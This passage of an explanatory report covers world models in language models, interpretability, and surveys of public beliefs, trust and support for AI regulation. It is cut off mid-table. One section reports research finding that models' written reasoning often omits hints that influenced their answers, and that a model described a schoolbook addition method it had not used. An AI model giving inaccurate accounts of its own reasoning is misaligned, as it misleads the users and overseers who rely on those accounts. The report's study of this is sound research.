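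The researchers then trained the orbit-predicting model a little further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes that force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A model that had learned this law should need very few examples. This model's answers were poor, and when the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted them, they got a different one for each of five groups of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. The model seemed to predict orbits using a collection of tricks rather than a general law.

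Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, but the model had no initial information that token 3,000 lies next to token 3,001. It learned the layout of space only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not have found Newton's law. Liu and colleagues gave their models coordinates as plain numbers and added noise in training so that small errors would not build up. A model with access to a long history of positions then fitted ellipses, as Kepler had, while one limited to the most recent positions represented forces, as Newton had.

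The Vafa studies show that excellent predictions are not proof of a coherent world model. The replies show that a model may have one despite behaving badly, and that whether one forms depends on the data and the design. Neither side's results support a general claim about whether language models contain world models. Beckmann and colleagues would instead ask which parts of the world a model represents and whether it can use those representations when a task requires them.

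Larger models, too, can encode information without being able to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models could work with new meanings given only in the prompt. Models with downloadable weights often encoded the new meanings internally but failed to use them in the task. The most advanced reasoning models did better, but only some of the time.

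### How much researchers can see inside a model

The taxi study gives a fair idea of what interpretability can achieve under good conditions. Beckmann and colleagues assigned 93.5% of the model's illegal turns to four kinds of internal failure, and showed by editing the model that these failures caused the errors. But their model did only one thing, and they had a complete street map to check it against. No one has a comparable reference for everything a chatbot can write about. Beckmann and colleagues leave more complex worlds to future research.

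The methods Keller and Eisenmann review for large models range from studying single neurons to circuit tracing, in which researchers try to follow the steps between a prompt and an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used circuit tracing on one of the company's smaller commercial models in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They reported that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing.

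One success concerned how a model added 36 and 59. It estimated the rough size of the answer and, in parallel, calculated the last digit, then combined the two to get 95. Few people add this way, and Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, consider such parallel use of very different mechanisms a main way in which models differ from human thinkers. They also argue that findings from inside models make it increasingly hard to maintain that models merely imitate language. They think the useful question is how a model's understanding resembles and differs from ours.

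The phrase "black box", common in political debate, understates what researchers know about some models and some questions, but it is roughly right about most individual answers from a large chatbot. Researchers can partly explain some of these answers after considerable work, but they cannot yet do so on demand.

### Whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer

The reasoning that many chatbots write out before they answer may not show how they reached the answer. When Lindsey's team asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one. That method is correct, but it wasn't the one the model had used. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to add in some other way.

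The model gave that explanation after it had answered. Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested the reasoning that models write before they answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to A with the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it, so an accurate record of its reasoning should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the rest, the models usually gave other reasons for the answer.

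Developers have since replaced both models, and the percentages may not hold for their successors. Written reasoning is still useful despite these results. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* suggests that long written reasoning partly explains why advanced models can use internal information that would otherwise go unused. A model may also have to write down some of its steps when a hard problem takes many of them. But reasoning can help produce an answer without fully accounting for it. Mentioning a consideration is evidence that it mattered, while leaving one out is much weaker evidence that it didn't.

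### Is it still autocomplete?

In papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the possible shapes of four-dimensional space. GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. It was one of many such results that year.

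Whether these results refute the claim that models are "just autocomplete" depends on what the speaker means. If it means that a model produces its output one token at a time, the claim is still true. If it means that a model can only repeat or rearrange what people have already written, the results refute it in any interesting sense. No training text contained the disproof, because nobody had found one. Plausible text would not have been enough either, because a proof checker rejects any argument with an invalid step. The disproof may still rearrange known symbols and methods, as every proof does, including those by people.

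The results settle less about understanding. Someone who judges understanding by ability will find it hard to deny that a system that solves such problems understands some mathematics. Bender and Koller could answer that a proof is form, that a checker tests form, and that the system still has no intent to communicate. The Vafa studies give a different reason for caution by showing that a model can perform superbly on one task and fail on a closely related one. Lin thinks current models have substantial "functional understanding" within limited domains but lack the body, continuous learning and stable internal state that human-like understanding would need.

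### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

Researchers broadly agree that:

- chatbots generate their text, though they sometimes copy;
- training on sequences alone can give a small model an internal map or board that it uses;
- accurate predictions do not prove that a model has a coherent picture of the world;
- nobody can fully explain most individual answers from a large model;
- written reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer.

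They dispute:

- whether meaning requires an intention to communicate, or contact with the world beyond text;
- whether current models understand language, and whether they are intelligent;
- how far results from Othello and taxi routes apply to commercial chatbots. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes the choice between "stochastic parrots" and world models as still central to the field.

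It remains unknown:

- how complete and reliable the world models in the newest chatbots are;
- how often the written reasoning of those chatbots omits a real cause;
- whether the mathematical results of 2026 have changed researchers' minds about intelligence or understanding.

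## What the public believes about chatbots

In the Searchlight poll, 45% of American adults thought that a chatbot consults a database, 28% that it guesses the next words, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a person in the background writes each reply. Mishra's *How do people think AI works?*, which gives these figures, also reports what the respondents believed about training. Only 39% said that AI systems learned to write by reading huge amounts of text. A third believed that programmers had written down rules for writing, and 23% that people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

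The 6% may be mostly noise. When the pollsters asked what chatbots do, 5% of the sample said chatbots mainly play video games, and another 5% said they control robots. Some people answer any poll carelessly, and 42% of this sample had never used a chatbot.

The 28% is also an uncertain measure of how many people knew the answer. The four shares add up to 100%, so people with no idea apparently had to pick something. If they had chosen evenly among the four answers, a quarter of them would have been right by luck, and a score of 28% would mean only 4% of all respondents knew. They clearly did not choose evenly, since one wrong answer drew 45% and another 6%, but some of the 28% were probably lucky. On the other hand, the word "guessing" may have put off people who did know. Someone who understands that a model assigns probabilities to words might still hesitate to call it guessing when nearly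 all the probability goes to "Canberra".

The answers about training are easier to interpret. The 23% who chose typed-in answers were partly right, because people do write example replies for developers, though for InstructGPT they wrote thousands, not millions. The third who chose programmers' rules were wrong. Graduates, frequent users and the youngest adults did better on this question, although frequent use made no difference to belief in the database.

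### Most people know that chatbots make mistakes

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 2,519 American adults online for the University of Wisconsin–Madison between 7 and 16 October 2025, and asked how much people agreed with statements about AI's mistakes.

| Statement (slightly shortened) | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Correct response |
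|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI's definitive answer might still be wrong | 74% | 20% | 5% | Agree |
| AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question | 66% | 25% | 9% | Agree |
| AI connected to the internet will never make things up | 9% | 24% | 68% | Disagree |
| With a well-written prompt, AI will always tell the truth | 18% | 31% | 51% | Disagree |
| AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way | 15% | 36% | 49% | Disagree |

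Some people's habit of agreeing with almost anything on a questionnaire cannot explain these results, because people did about as well on the internet statement, where the correct answer was to disagree, as on the one about factual questions, where it was to agree. But the top three statements are easy, because it is hard to deny that something "might" be wrong or to believe that it will "never" go wrong.

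People did worse on the two statements about when mistakes happen. Only about half rejected the idea that a good prompt guarantees the truth, or that AI invents things only when somebody misuses it. Most of the others had no opinion. Many Americans, then, know that chatbots make mistakes but can't rule out that the user is to blame. People who blame the user will probably reword the question when an answer seems doubtful, although checking the answer elsewhere would be more useful.

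The Searchlight pollsters also asked what "hallucination" means when applied to AI. Just 51% picked the right meaning, while 21% thought it meant that "the AI creates images in its mind" and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed the system. Mishra concludes that half the public does not know that AI can make things up. But the Wisconsin figures suggest that the question mainly tested knowledge of jargon. Only 40% of that sample said they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating, yet 66% knew that it can get facts wrong. Someone who has never seen the technical use of the word could reasonably guess that a hallucination involves images.

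### How a person can believe in the database and expect mistakes

The two surveys are compatible. Searchlight asked how a chatbot produces an answer, while Eom and colleagues asked whether the answer can be wrong. Someone can believe that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database and still think they can be wrong, because databases contain errors too.

If both samples represent American adults, 45% believe in the database and 74% accept that a definitive answer might be wrong. Those shares add up to 119%, so at least 19% of adults must believe both, and as many as 45% could. People can also learn about mistakes without having any idea what causes them. In the Wisconsin survey, 53% said AI had given them a wrong answer that sounded real.

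Chatbots with web search make the database answer harder to judge. In *Close encounters of the AI kind*, Rainie (2025) reports an Elon University survey of 500 American users of language models, conducted from 21 to 23 January 2025. The survey gave about half of them one list of tasks, and 68% of that group said they used the models to find facts quickly, like a search engine. The Next Web (2026) reports a Pew survey in which searching for information was the most common use, named by 42% of chatbot users.

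Some of the 45% who chose "database" may have watched a chatbot list the web pages it was consulting, and so know that it looks things up. Searchlight offered no answer that described this, and "database" may have seemed the closest. That choice is still wrong, because a chatbot composes its answer even when it searches the web, but it is a much smaller mistake than thinking that every reply is stored in advance. We cannot tell how many of the 45% made the smaller mistake.

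Even if the people who chose the database answer were thinking of web search, false beliefs about how chatbots work are common, since 21% chose a prewritten script and a third thought that programmers wrote the rules. A better survey might ask whether two people who type the same question at the same moment will get the same reply, word for word, and allow "don't know" as an answer. People who believe in a database or a script should say yes, whatever they call the place where the answers are kept.

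### When a model "acts like" it understands

Beliefs about minds are harder to measure, because small changes in wording can alter what an answer means. Rainie asked users whether the model they used most "acts like it" understands them. He reports the result as 40%, counting those who said much or some of the time. Another 30% said "at least a small amount of the time", so the result could equally be reported as 70%. Only 19% said not at all.

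Neither figure shows how many people think that models understand. Someone certain that language models understand nothing could still agree that they act as if they do. The same wording affects another item, on which 69% of respondents said that the model acts, at least a little, as though it learns from its encounters with them. That is accurate for a product that saves notes about its users. It would be a misconception only if respondents meant that the model's weights change as they type.

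Rainie asked users more directly whether the models are smarter than they are. About half (49%) said yes, 18% said about as smart, and 20% said less smart. Over the same winter, only 29% of the researchers surveyed by Højer and colleagues agreed that current systems are intelligent. Users seem to rate the models more highly than researchers did, but the two surveys asked different questions. A person may call a chatbot smarter because it knows more history than she does, while a researcher who thinks intelligence requires flexible reasoning may not call the same chatbot intelligent. The users' answer depends partly on what they mean by "smart", so we can't call it an error.

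People can use words about minds loosely. In a survey from Wisconsin, 65% of respondents agreed that generative AI systems should be "held responsible" for the consequences of their decisions, yet 56% denied that such systems can tell right from wrong, so at least 21% gave both answers. It seems more likely that many of them were thinking of the company that made the system than that they believe a machine can be guilty without knowing right from wrong.

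### How a rating of 2 out of 100 joins a majority

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 American adults in July and August 2024 to rate ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 (clearly does). News reports on such ratings have sometimes given the impression that most people think chatbots are conscious.

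About 43% of participants gave ChatGPT the lowest rating for consciousness, 1 on a scale to 100. The researchers correctly counted the other 57% as attributing some possibility of consciousness to it, but that group includes every rating from 2 to 100. The median rating was 6, and a minority of high ratings pulled the average up to 21.5. Participants also rated ChatGPT on twenty specific mental states. They rated abilities such as reasoning and memory much higher (59 on average) than experiences such as fear and pleasure (12).

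A year earlier, two of the same researchers had run a similar survey of 300 Americans, a third of whom chose the lowest rating. The University of Waterloo's press release was headlined "Is AI Conscious? Most people say yes". Live Science's headline, "Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'", lacked even the hint of doubt in that question. The body of each report was more careful. Live Science noted, for example, that lay people do not understand consciousness as a neuroscientist or psychologist would.

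*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) avoided part of this problem by defining subjective experience for respondents as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain. In May 2024, the survey put the same questions to 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The table gives the median probabilities.

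| AI systems with subjective experience | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Exist now (May 2024) | 5% | 1% |
| Will exist by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Will exist by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Will never exist | 25% | 10% |

The public was slightly more likely than AI researchers to think that conscious AI already existed, and also more likely to think it never would. Overall, the two groups' forecasts did not differ significantly, so if the public is wrong about machine consciousness, most AI researchers are making a similar mistake.

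The public and researchers disagreed about what consciousness is needed for. Most of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no ability on the list that a majority of researchers thought required it. This difference may become important as models improve. Someone who thinks only a conscious being can write a complex book, and then reads a good one by a chatbot, has to conclude that the chatbot is conscious, that the book is worse than it looks, or that the original assumption was wrong.

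*AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a survey by Anthis and colleagues in which about 20% of American adults said that sentient AI already exists. This is compatible with the 5% median, because a median depends only on the middle response and stays the same however certain the top fifth are.

### Whether people mean it

Survey researchers usually treat what people say about chatbots as what they believe. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) argues that a person may say "ChatGPT is conscious" without thinking it. The same goes for indirect remarks, such as that a chatbot "cares". People also call their car stubborn on cold mornings, and nobody takes this as evidence that they misunderstand how engines work.

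Some of this talk may be literally true, however, and *Three frameworks for AI mentality* sets out an argument for that view. The easiest way to predict what ChatGPT will reply is to treat it as a helpful and honest assistant with beliefs and goals. These predictions often succeed, and one explanation is that the model really does have something like beliefs and goals. Even if that is right, the argument doesn't show that the model feels anything, since a system might have beliefs and goals without feelings.

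The features that make a chatbot seem conscious may also have little to do with whether it is. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which people judged extracts of dialogue. Apparent knowledge affected their judgments less than expressions of emotion and reflection on the speaker's own thinking. A chatbot that writes "I'm not sure I was right about that" may therefore seem more conscious than one that correctly lists the kings of France. The same feature made some people more inclined to see consciousness and others less. Developers can train a model to use more or less of this language, so a company could change how conscious its product seems without changing its other abilities.

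People who use chatbots more also tend to see more of a mind in them. Live Science reports that heavier users are more inclined to think chatbots are conscious. In the Elon survey, 82% of people who regularly had spoken conversations with a model felt that it acts as if it understands them, compared with 53% of those who never had such conversations. Conversation may create this impression, but people who feel understood also have more reason to keep talking.

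### A public sample that denied AI creativity

In a 2025 survey by Loakman and Lin, the public was more sceptical of AI's abilities than AI practitioners were. When asked whether AI systems are capable of being creative, 74% of the public gave the most negative of five answers, compared with 32% of practitioners. The public was also firmer in denying that AI is capable of "thinking and being conscious", with an average of 1.44 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.22 for practitioners. That item combines two questions, so a practitioner who believes that models think but are not conscious has no good way to answer it.

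This result conflicts with that of Dreksler and colleagues, who found the public slightly more willing than researchers to see experience in current AI. Differences between the samples probably explain much of the conflict. Loakman and Lin recruited their public group partly through Reddit and a website where people exchange survey answers. Most respondents were European, more than half were born between 1981 and 1996, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI. They were also unusually hostile to AI, with 83% calling its present effect on society negative. Loakman and Lin report that 10% of their own sample expected AI to do good in the long term, compared with 17% of the public in a Pew survey of Americans. A sample like this can show that strong scepticism exists, but not how common it is.

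People who deny that AI is creative are not clearly mistaken either. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may use "creativity" to mean the ability to produce unique ideas. In that sense the denial looks false, given AlphaEvolve's results in mathematics. Others think creativity requires intention and lived experience, so they can accept those results and still deny that AI is creative. Dislike of AI may also play a part, since people tend to rate work lower when they are told that AI made it.

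### Taking an explanation for a record

Chatbots usually give reasons with their answers, and it is natural to assume that the model used those reasons. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT's help in June 2024 and then interviewed them. Nine treated its responses as at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Some of them got this impression from links to sources, and others from step-by-step solutions to mathematics questions.

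One participant who disagreed said ChatGPT describes "how a normal person would reach the answer". Anthropic's researchers later saw their own model do this when it explained how it had added numbers.

Kim and colleagues say that the belief was especially common among people who knew little about language models, but their own list of participants hardly supports this. Of the 16 participants, five of the eight in the less knowledgeable group held the belief, as did four of the eight in the more knowledgeable group, including a self-described expert. All the firm objections the researchers quote did come from knowledgeable people. With so few participants, the most we can say is that knowing a good deal about language models does not reliably prevent the mistake.

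Chatbots that display their reasoning before they answer may encourage the belief that users can see how they work. The display shows text that the model has generated, not the calculations that produced it. A user quoted in *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) liked being able "to see its reasoning", probably after a conversation with DeepSeek-R1. In Anthropic's tests, DeepSeek-R1 was one of two models whose written reasoning often left out something that had influenced their answers. Researchers can also overstate what these displays reveal. *Watching AI Think* (2026) cites evidence that users often lack a clear idea of how chatbots produce responses, but describes reasoning models as letting people "visualise the model's inner workings".

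In a follow-up experiment, Kim and colleagues measured how explanations affect people's judgement. They gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions, each with a prepared response from an imaginary model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 78% of participants submitted the same answer, compared with 83% when it included one. Explanations also raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 78%, so they persuaded people whether or not the answer was right.

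Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Across the three explanations that contradicted themselves, 70% of participants still agreed with Theta, compared with 83% for the consistent ones. Links to sources were better than explanations at reducing agreement with wrong answers. When Theta gave no explanation, links lowered agreement from 78% to 68%, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

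These percentages exaggerate people's faith in AI, because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong unaided. Many participants would have chosen the same wrong answer without Theta. Comparing responses with and without explanations avoids this problem, since participants saw both kinds for the same set of questions.

### Too much credit and too little

Sorting these beliefs by the standard used for misconceptions leaves fewer clear errors than a list of survey results suggests.

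| Belief | How common | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% of US adults | False, but partly excused by web search |
| A chatbot follows a prewritten script | 21% of US adults | False |
| Programmers wrote the rules for how AI writes | 33% of US adults | False |
| A good prompt guarantees a true answer | 18% of US adults | False |
| A chatbot's explanation records how it reached the answer | 9 of 16 interviewees | False as a general rule |
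| Sentient AI already exists | About 20% of US adults | Contested, though most AI researchers think it unlikely |
| AI cannot be creative | Strongly held by 74% of a volunteer sample | Contested, and dependent on the definition |

Some misconceptions lead people to overestimate chatbots, such as the belief that a chatbot's explanation of its answer is a record of how it produced that answer. The belief that programmers wrote a chatbot's rules leads people to underestimate it instead, because written rules would never have produced most of what current chatbots can do.

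Believing that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database can lead people to overestimate or underestimate it. A good database is more reliable than a language model, so they may trust a chatbot too much when it gives the date of a battle. They should also expect it to fail at writing a condolence letter to a particular neighbour about her dog, because no database contains that letter, yet a chatbot can write it in seconds. Whether the public overestimates or underestimates chatbots therefore depends on the ability in question. Judging by these surveys, people are warier of factual mistakes than the database figure implies, and their views on chatbot consciousness are close to those of AI researchers. They most clearly overestimate a model's ability to explain itself, and are least aware of how much it can learn from text without anyone writing rules for it.

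The surveys also date from 2024 and 2025, before the mathematical results of 2026. People who judged chatbots correctly in 2024, and have not revised that judgement, underestimate today's chatbots.

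## Whether knowledge changes trust and support for regulation

Correcting a false belief about chatbots affects policy only if it changes what somebody trusts, does or votes for. The older form of the deficit model predicts that people who learn how AI works will like it more and see less need to restrain it. The contextual model predicts that their values and their trust in companies and governments will matter more than this knowledge. Researchers have tested these predictions mostly with surveys, and few have run experiments that change what people know. Researchers who study what people want from regulation seldom ask them how a chatbot produces its answers, a question that the Searchlight and Wisconsin surveys included.

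### Three quiz questions in seven countries

The largest of these studies covers Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, at least 2,000 in each country. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7. The overall average was 5.28, and country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

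They then estimated how support differed between groups that were alike in the other respects they had measured.

| Groups compared | Difference in support (points on the 7-point scale) |
|---|---|
| High and low education | +0.66 |
| People who see AI as a risk and people who see it as an opportunity | +0.63 |
| High and low income | +0.62 |
| Aged 65 or over and aged 18 to 34 | +0.60 |
| High and low knowledge of AI | +0.26 |
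| High and low trust in government | +0.12 (could be chance) |
| Left and centre | +0.09 (could be chance) |
| Right and centre | −0.04 (could be chance) |

People who knew more about AI wanted slightly more regulation, which doesn't fit the expectation that education will calm the public. The difference is roughly 0.07 on the scale that Allum and colleagues used for science in general, about the same as the link between knowing biology and accepting genetically modified food.

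The effect of knowledge also depends on how it is measured. Lundgren and Tallberg put people in the high-knowledge group if they answered all three multiple-choice questions correctly, and about 23% did. One question asked which item on a list is an AI application, and the wrong answers included an electric pencil sharpener. Another asked which company develops AI: Anthropic, Maersk (a shipping firm), Rio Tinto (a mining firm) or Allianz (an insurer). The last asked for a feared consequence of AI, and the right answer was convincing fake videos. Someone who follows the news could answer all three correctly and still believe that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. The quiz mostly measures whether people have been paying attention to AI, including its possible dangers.

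Some respondents may also not have been paying attention. About 39% failed a demanding check that told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. People who click at random have a 1 in 125 chance of answering all three quiz questions correctly, and their answers to the question about regulation will average 4. Nearly all of them would land in the low-knowledge group and lower its average support. If they made up a tenth of that group (an invented figure), they would account for about half of the 0.26. Lundgren and Tallberg repeated their analysis of people's choices between proposals without the inattentive respondents and found much the same preferences, but they did not do this for the link between knowledge and support. They also describe their analysis of who supports regulation as exploratory, meaning that they had not committed to it before seeing the data.

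In the study, support for regulating AI was related to some values but not others. Views on income equality, public ownership and welfare, which made up the study's measure of ideology, were almost unrelated to support. But people who would give up some national sovereignty to solve global problems were more likely to support regulation. The correlation was 0.23, about twice that for perceived risk (0.11). The questions on sovereignty and regulation came one after the other and used the same agreement scale, so a habit of agreeing may explain part of the correlation.

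The study included an experiment, but it varied the proposals, not what people knew. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary rules for AI in workplaces, policing or war, and chose one from each pair. The rules aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Aiming at safety rather than innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by about 12 percentage points. The effect was 22 points in the UK and 17 in the US, but only 3 in India and 1 in China, where it could be due to chance. Having governments write the rules added about 3 points, as did making them international.

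People with high and low quiz scores preferred safety to about the same degree, but high scorers more strongly preferred that governments, rather than technology firms, write the rules. People who trusted their government also had this stronger preference, although trust made no clear difference to whether they wanted regulation at all.

### Values before ChatGPT and trust after it

Values looked far more important in an earlier American study. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,524 adults in spring 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. They also surveyed 425 students, most of whom worked in computing, who had just finished a graduate AI course at Georgia Tech.

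The researchers measured four values: individualism, egalitarianism, a general dislike of taking risks, and techno-scepticism. Individualists think people should look after their own welfare without interference from society, and egalitarians want less inequality between groups. The researchers measured techno-scepticism by agreement with statements such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". A statistical model with these values, age, income, politics and other factors accounted for about 20% of the variation in the public's support for government regulation. When the researchers removed the paths from values to attitudes, the figure fell to 8%.

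How much people expected to benefit from AI strongly predicted whether they wanted society to use it, but barely predicted whether they wanted the government to regulate it. Older and more conservative Americans, for instance, saw less benefit in AI and were less supportive of both its use and government regulation of it. Someone who dislikes both AI and government has reasons both to support and to oppose government regulation of AI.

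For *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023 about slowing down AI development and banning some of it, such as the development of AI smarter than humans. On a scale from 1 to 7, average support was 4.8 for slowing down and 4.7 for bans.

Perceived risk was the best predictor of support for both slowing AI down and bans. After adjustment for trust, demographics and exposure to AI, a person one standard deviation above average in perceived risk was about half a standard deviation more supportive of slowing AI down and 0.59 standard deviations more supportive of bans. This finding may be less informative than it looks, because the risk questions asked whether AI may harm the respondent, the country or future generations, and whether it is likely to cause human extinction. People who said yes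 would be expected to want to slow it down.

The result for trust in government calls for more caution because it varies with the measure and the analysis. Bullock and colleagues averaged one question about trust with two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. In the full analysis, higher scores went with slightly more support for slowing down (0.16) and for bans (0.12). With the trust question alone, both figures fell to 0.08. The simple correlation between the trust question and support for slowing down, however, was negative (−0.28).

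Among people with similar trust in AI companies and in AI itself, those who trusted government more on AI also supported restrictions more. Across all respondents, the relationship reverses because people who trust government on AI also tend to trust AI companies (a correlation of 0.68) and AI itself (0.62), and people who trust the companies and the technology see less reason to slow them down. If these links are causal, a campaign that raised trust in all three at once could reduce the demand for regulation.

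### Why the surveys disagree

| Survey | What people could support | How it measured knowledge | What predicted support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries, 2025 | "AI requires regulation" | Three quiz questions | Education, perceived risk, income, age and, more weakly, knowledge |
| US, 2021 | AI "regulated by the government" | It compared the public with AI students | Values, politics and age |
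| US, 2023 | Slowing or banning AI development | It asked how often people encountered AI | Perceived risk and three kinds of trust |

Much of the disagreement between the surveys probably comes from differences in their questions. The seven-country survey asked about regulation without naming a regulator, so an American conservative could agree that AI requires regulation while hoping that the industry would write the rules. The 2021 survey named the government, and American liberals and conservatives are divided largely by their attitudes to government. The 2023 survey proposed halting something, so it makes sense that fear predicted the answers far better there than in the seven-country survey, which asked only about rules of some kind.

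The two American studies also overlap more than their labels suggest. Agreeing that technology has become dangerous counts as holding a value in the 2021 study, but would count as perceiving a risk in the 2023 one. The studies would look more alike if O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had called their values scale "perceived danger".

Place and time may matter too. "Left" and "right" mean different things in China and Brazil, so ideology could have opposite effects in different countries that cancel out in the seven-country average. Older people were less supportive of regulation in the 2021 American survey but more supportive in the seven countries in 2025. The studies differ in too many other ways for us to attribute this change to ChatGPT, which was released between them.

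None of the three studies gives much support to the idea that people want regulation because they don't understand AI. The only one with a quiz found a weak relationship in the opposite direction. None of them can test the interaction equation, because they did not measure technical and institutional knowledge separately. The quiz counted recognising Anthropic as an AI company, which is, if anything, a small piece of institutional knowledge, in the same score as knowing that face recognition uses AI.

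### People who use chatbots trust them

Surveys suggest that trust in chatbots is linked more to experience than to schooling. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked 2,002 British adults in December 2025 how much they trusted information from chatbots and other sources.

| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 71% | 24% |
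| Climate change | 70% | 24% |
| Legal matters | 69% | 19% |
| Health | 67% | 18% |
| Elections | 63% | 16% |
| Personal relationships | 38% | 10% |

On every topic, people trusted chatbots less than experts or online search, but more than newspapers and television. This ranking is sensible in some respects, and "somewhat" is a mild word, so the table doesn't show that the British believe whatever a chatbot writes.

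People who used chatbots at least weekly had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting them compared with less frequent users, depending on the topic. If half of the less frequent users trusted chatbots on some topic, four times the odds would mean that 80% of the regular users did. Regular users also scored 19 points higher on a scale from 0 (more harm than benefit) to 100 (more benefit than harm). Having a degree made a difference of only 0.2 points.

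The figures are probably too high for Britain as a whole. Enock and Margetts recruited people through a website for paid studies, and 93% of them had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. This should affect the comparison between regular and other users less, but that comparison can't show whether using a chatbot builds trust, whether people who already trust chatbots use them more, or, probably, both.

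The survey did not test whether people know how chatbots work, and having a degree or using chatbots regularly does not mean that they do. In the Searchlight poll, regular users were no better than anyone else at rejecting the idea that chatbots work from a database. If the same is true in Britain, the people who trust chatbots most do not do so because they understand them. They may trust them because they have asked questions and received useful answers, which is how Wynne's farmers judged scientists. This way of judging works well for a recipe, where the user soon finds out if the advice was bad, but badly for a legal question whose answer the user never checks.

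### Do people who know less about AI like it more?

Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025) that people who know less about AI are typically more willing to use it. They did not find that these people thought AI was more capable or more ethical. They proposed instead that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, and seems less so as people learn more. They suggested that companies might benefit from marketing AI to people who know less about it.

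If they are right, the relationship runs in the opposite direction from the one the deficit model predicts. A later reanalysis, *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026), gives reason to be careful about one part of their evidence, a study of how often people used various AI tools. It found that most respondents had never used most of the tools, so a total score largely reflects how many kinds a person has tried.

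Suppose a survey measures receptiveness to AI by scoring people's use of five kinds of tool from 1 (never used) to 5 (used very often) and adding the scores. Dana uses a chatbot all day and no other tool, so she scores 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9. Eli has tried each tool once or twice and scores 2 on all five, for a total of 10. By this measure, Eli is more receptive to AI, though Dana relies on it far more. According to the reanalysis, the study's strongest evidence is that people with lower AI literacy are more likely to have tried several of the less common tools. This is narrower than the claim that they welcome AI in general. The reanalysis does not affect the paper's other studies.

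"AI literacy" may also cover several things that are related to attitudes toward AI in different ways. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), people who understood more about the ethics of AI found it less acceptable for both personal and professional uses. For personal uses, general skill with AI had no such link with whether people thought developers should build the system. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), by contrast, people who rated their own AI literacy highly were more tolerant of writers who used AI, and sometimes appreciated it. Self-rated literacy partly measures confidence, and confident users have probably had good experiences with AI.

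A course on prompting and a course on biased hiring software might both raise "AI literacy" but move students' attitudes in opposite directions, so it is hard to predict from a course's title how those attitudes will change.

### A machine, a tool or a companion

Measuring the effect of information requires assigning it at random. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this in November 2024 by randomly assigning 470 American adults without a background in computing to one of four groups. Three groups watched a video of under five minutes, and the fourth watched nothing.

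The three videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion, and each briefly explained that language models learn from data. In the middle section, one video presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third presented them as companions with intentions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, to what extent language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

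| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
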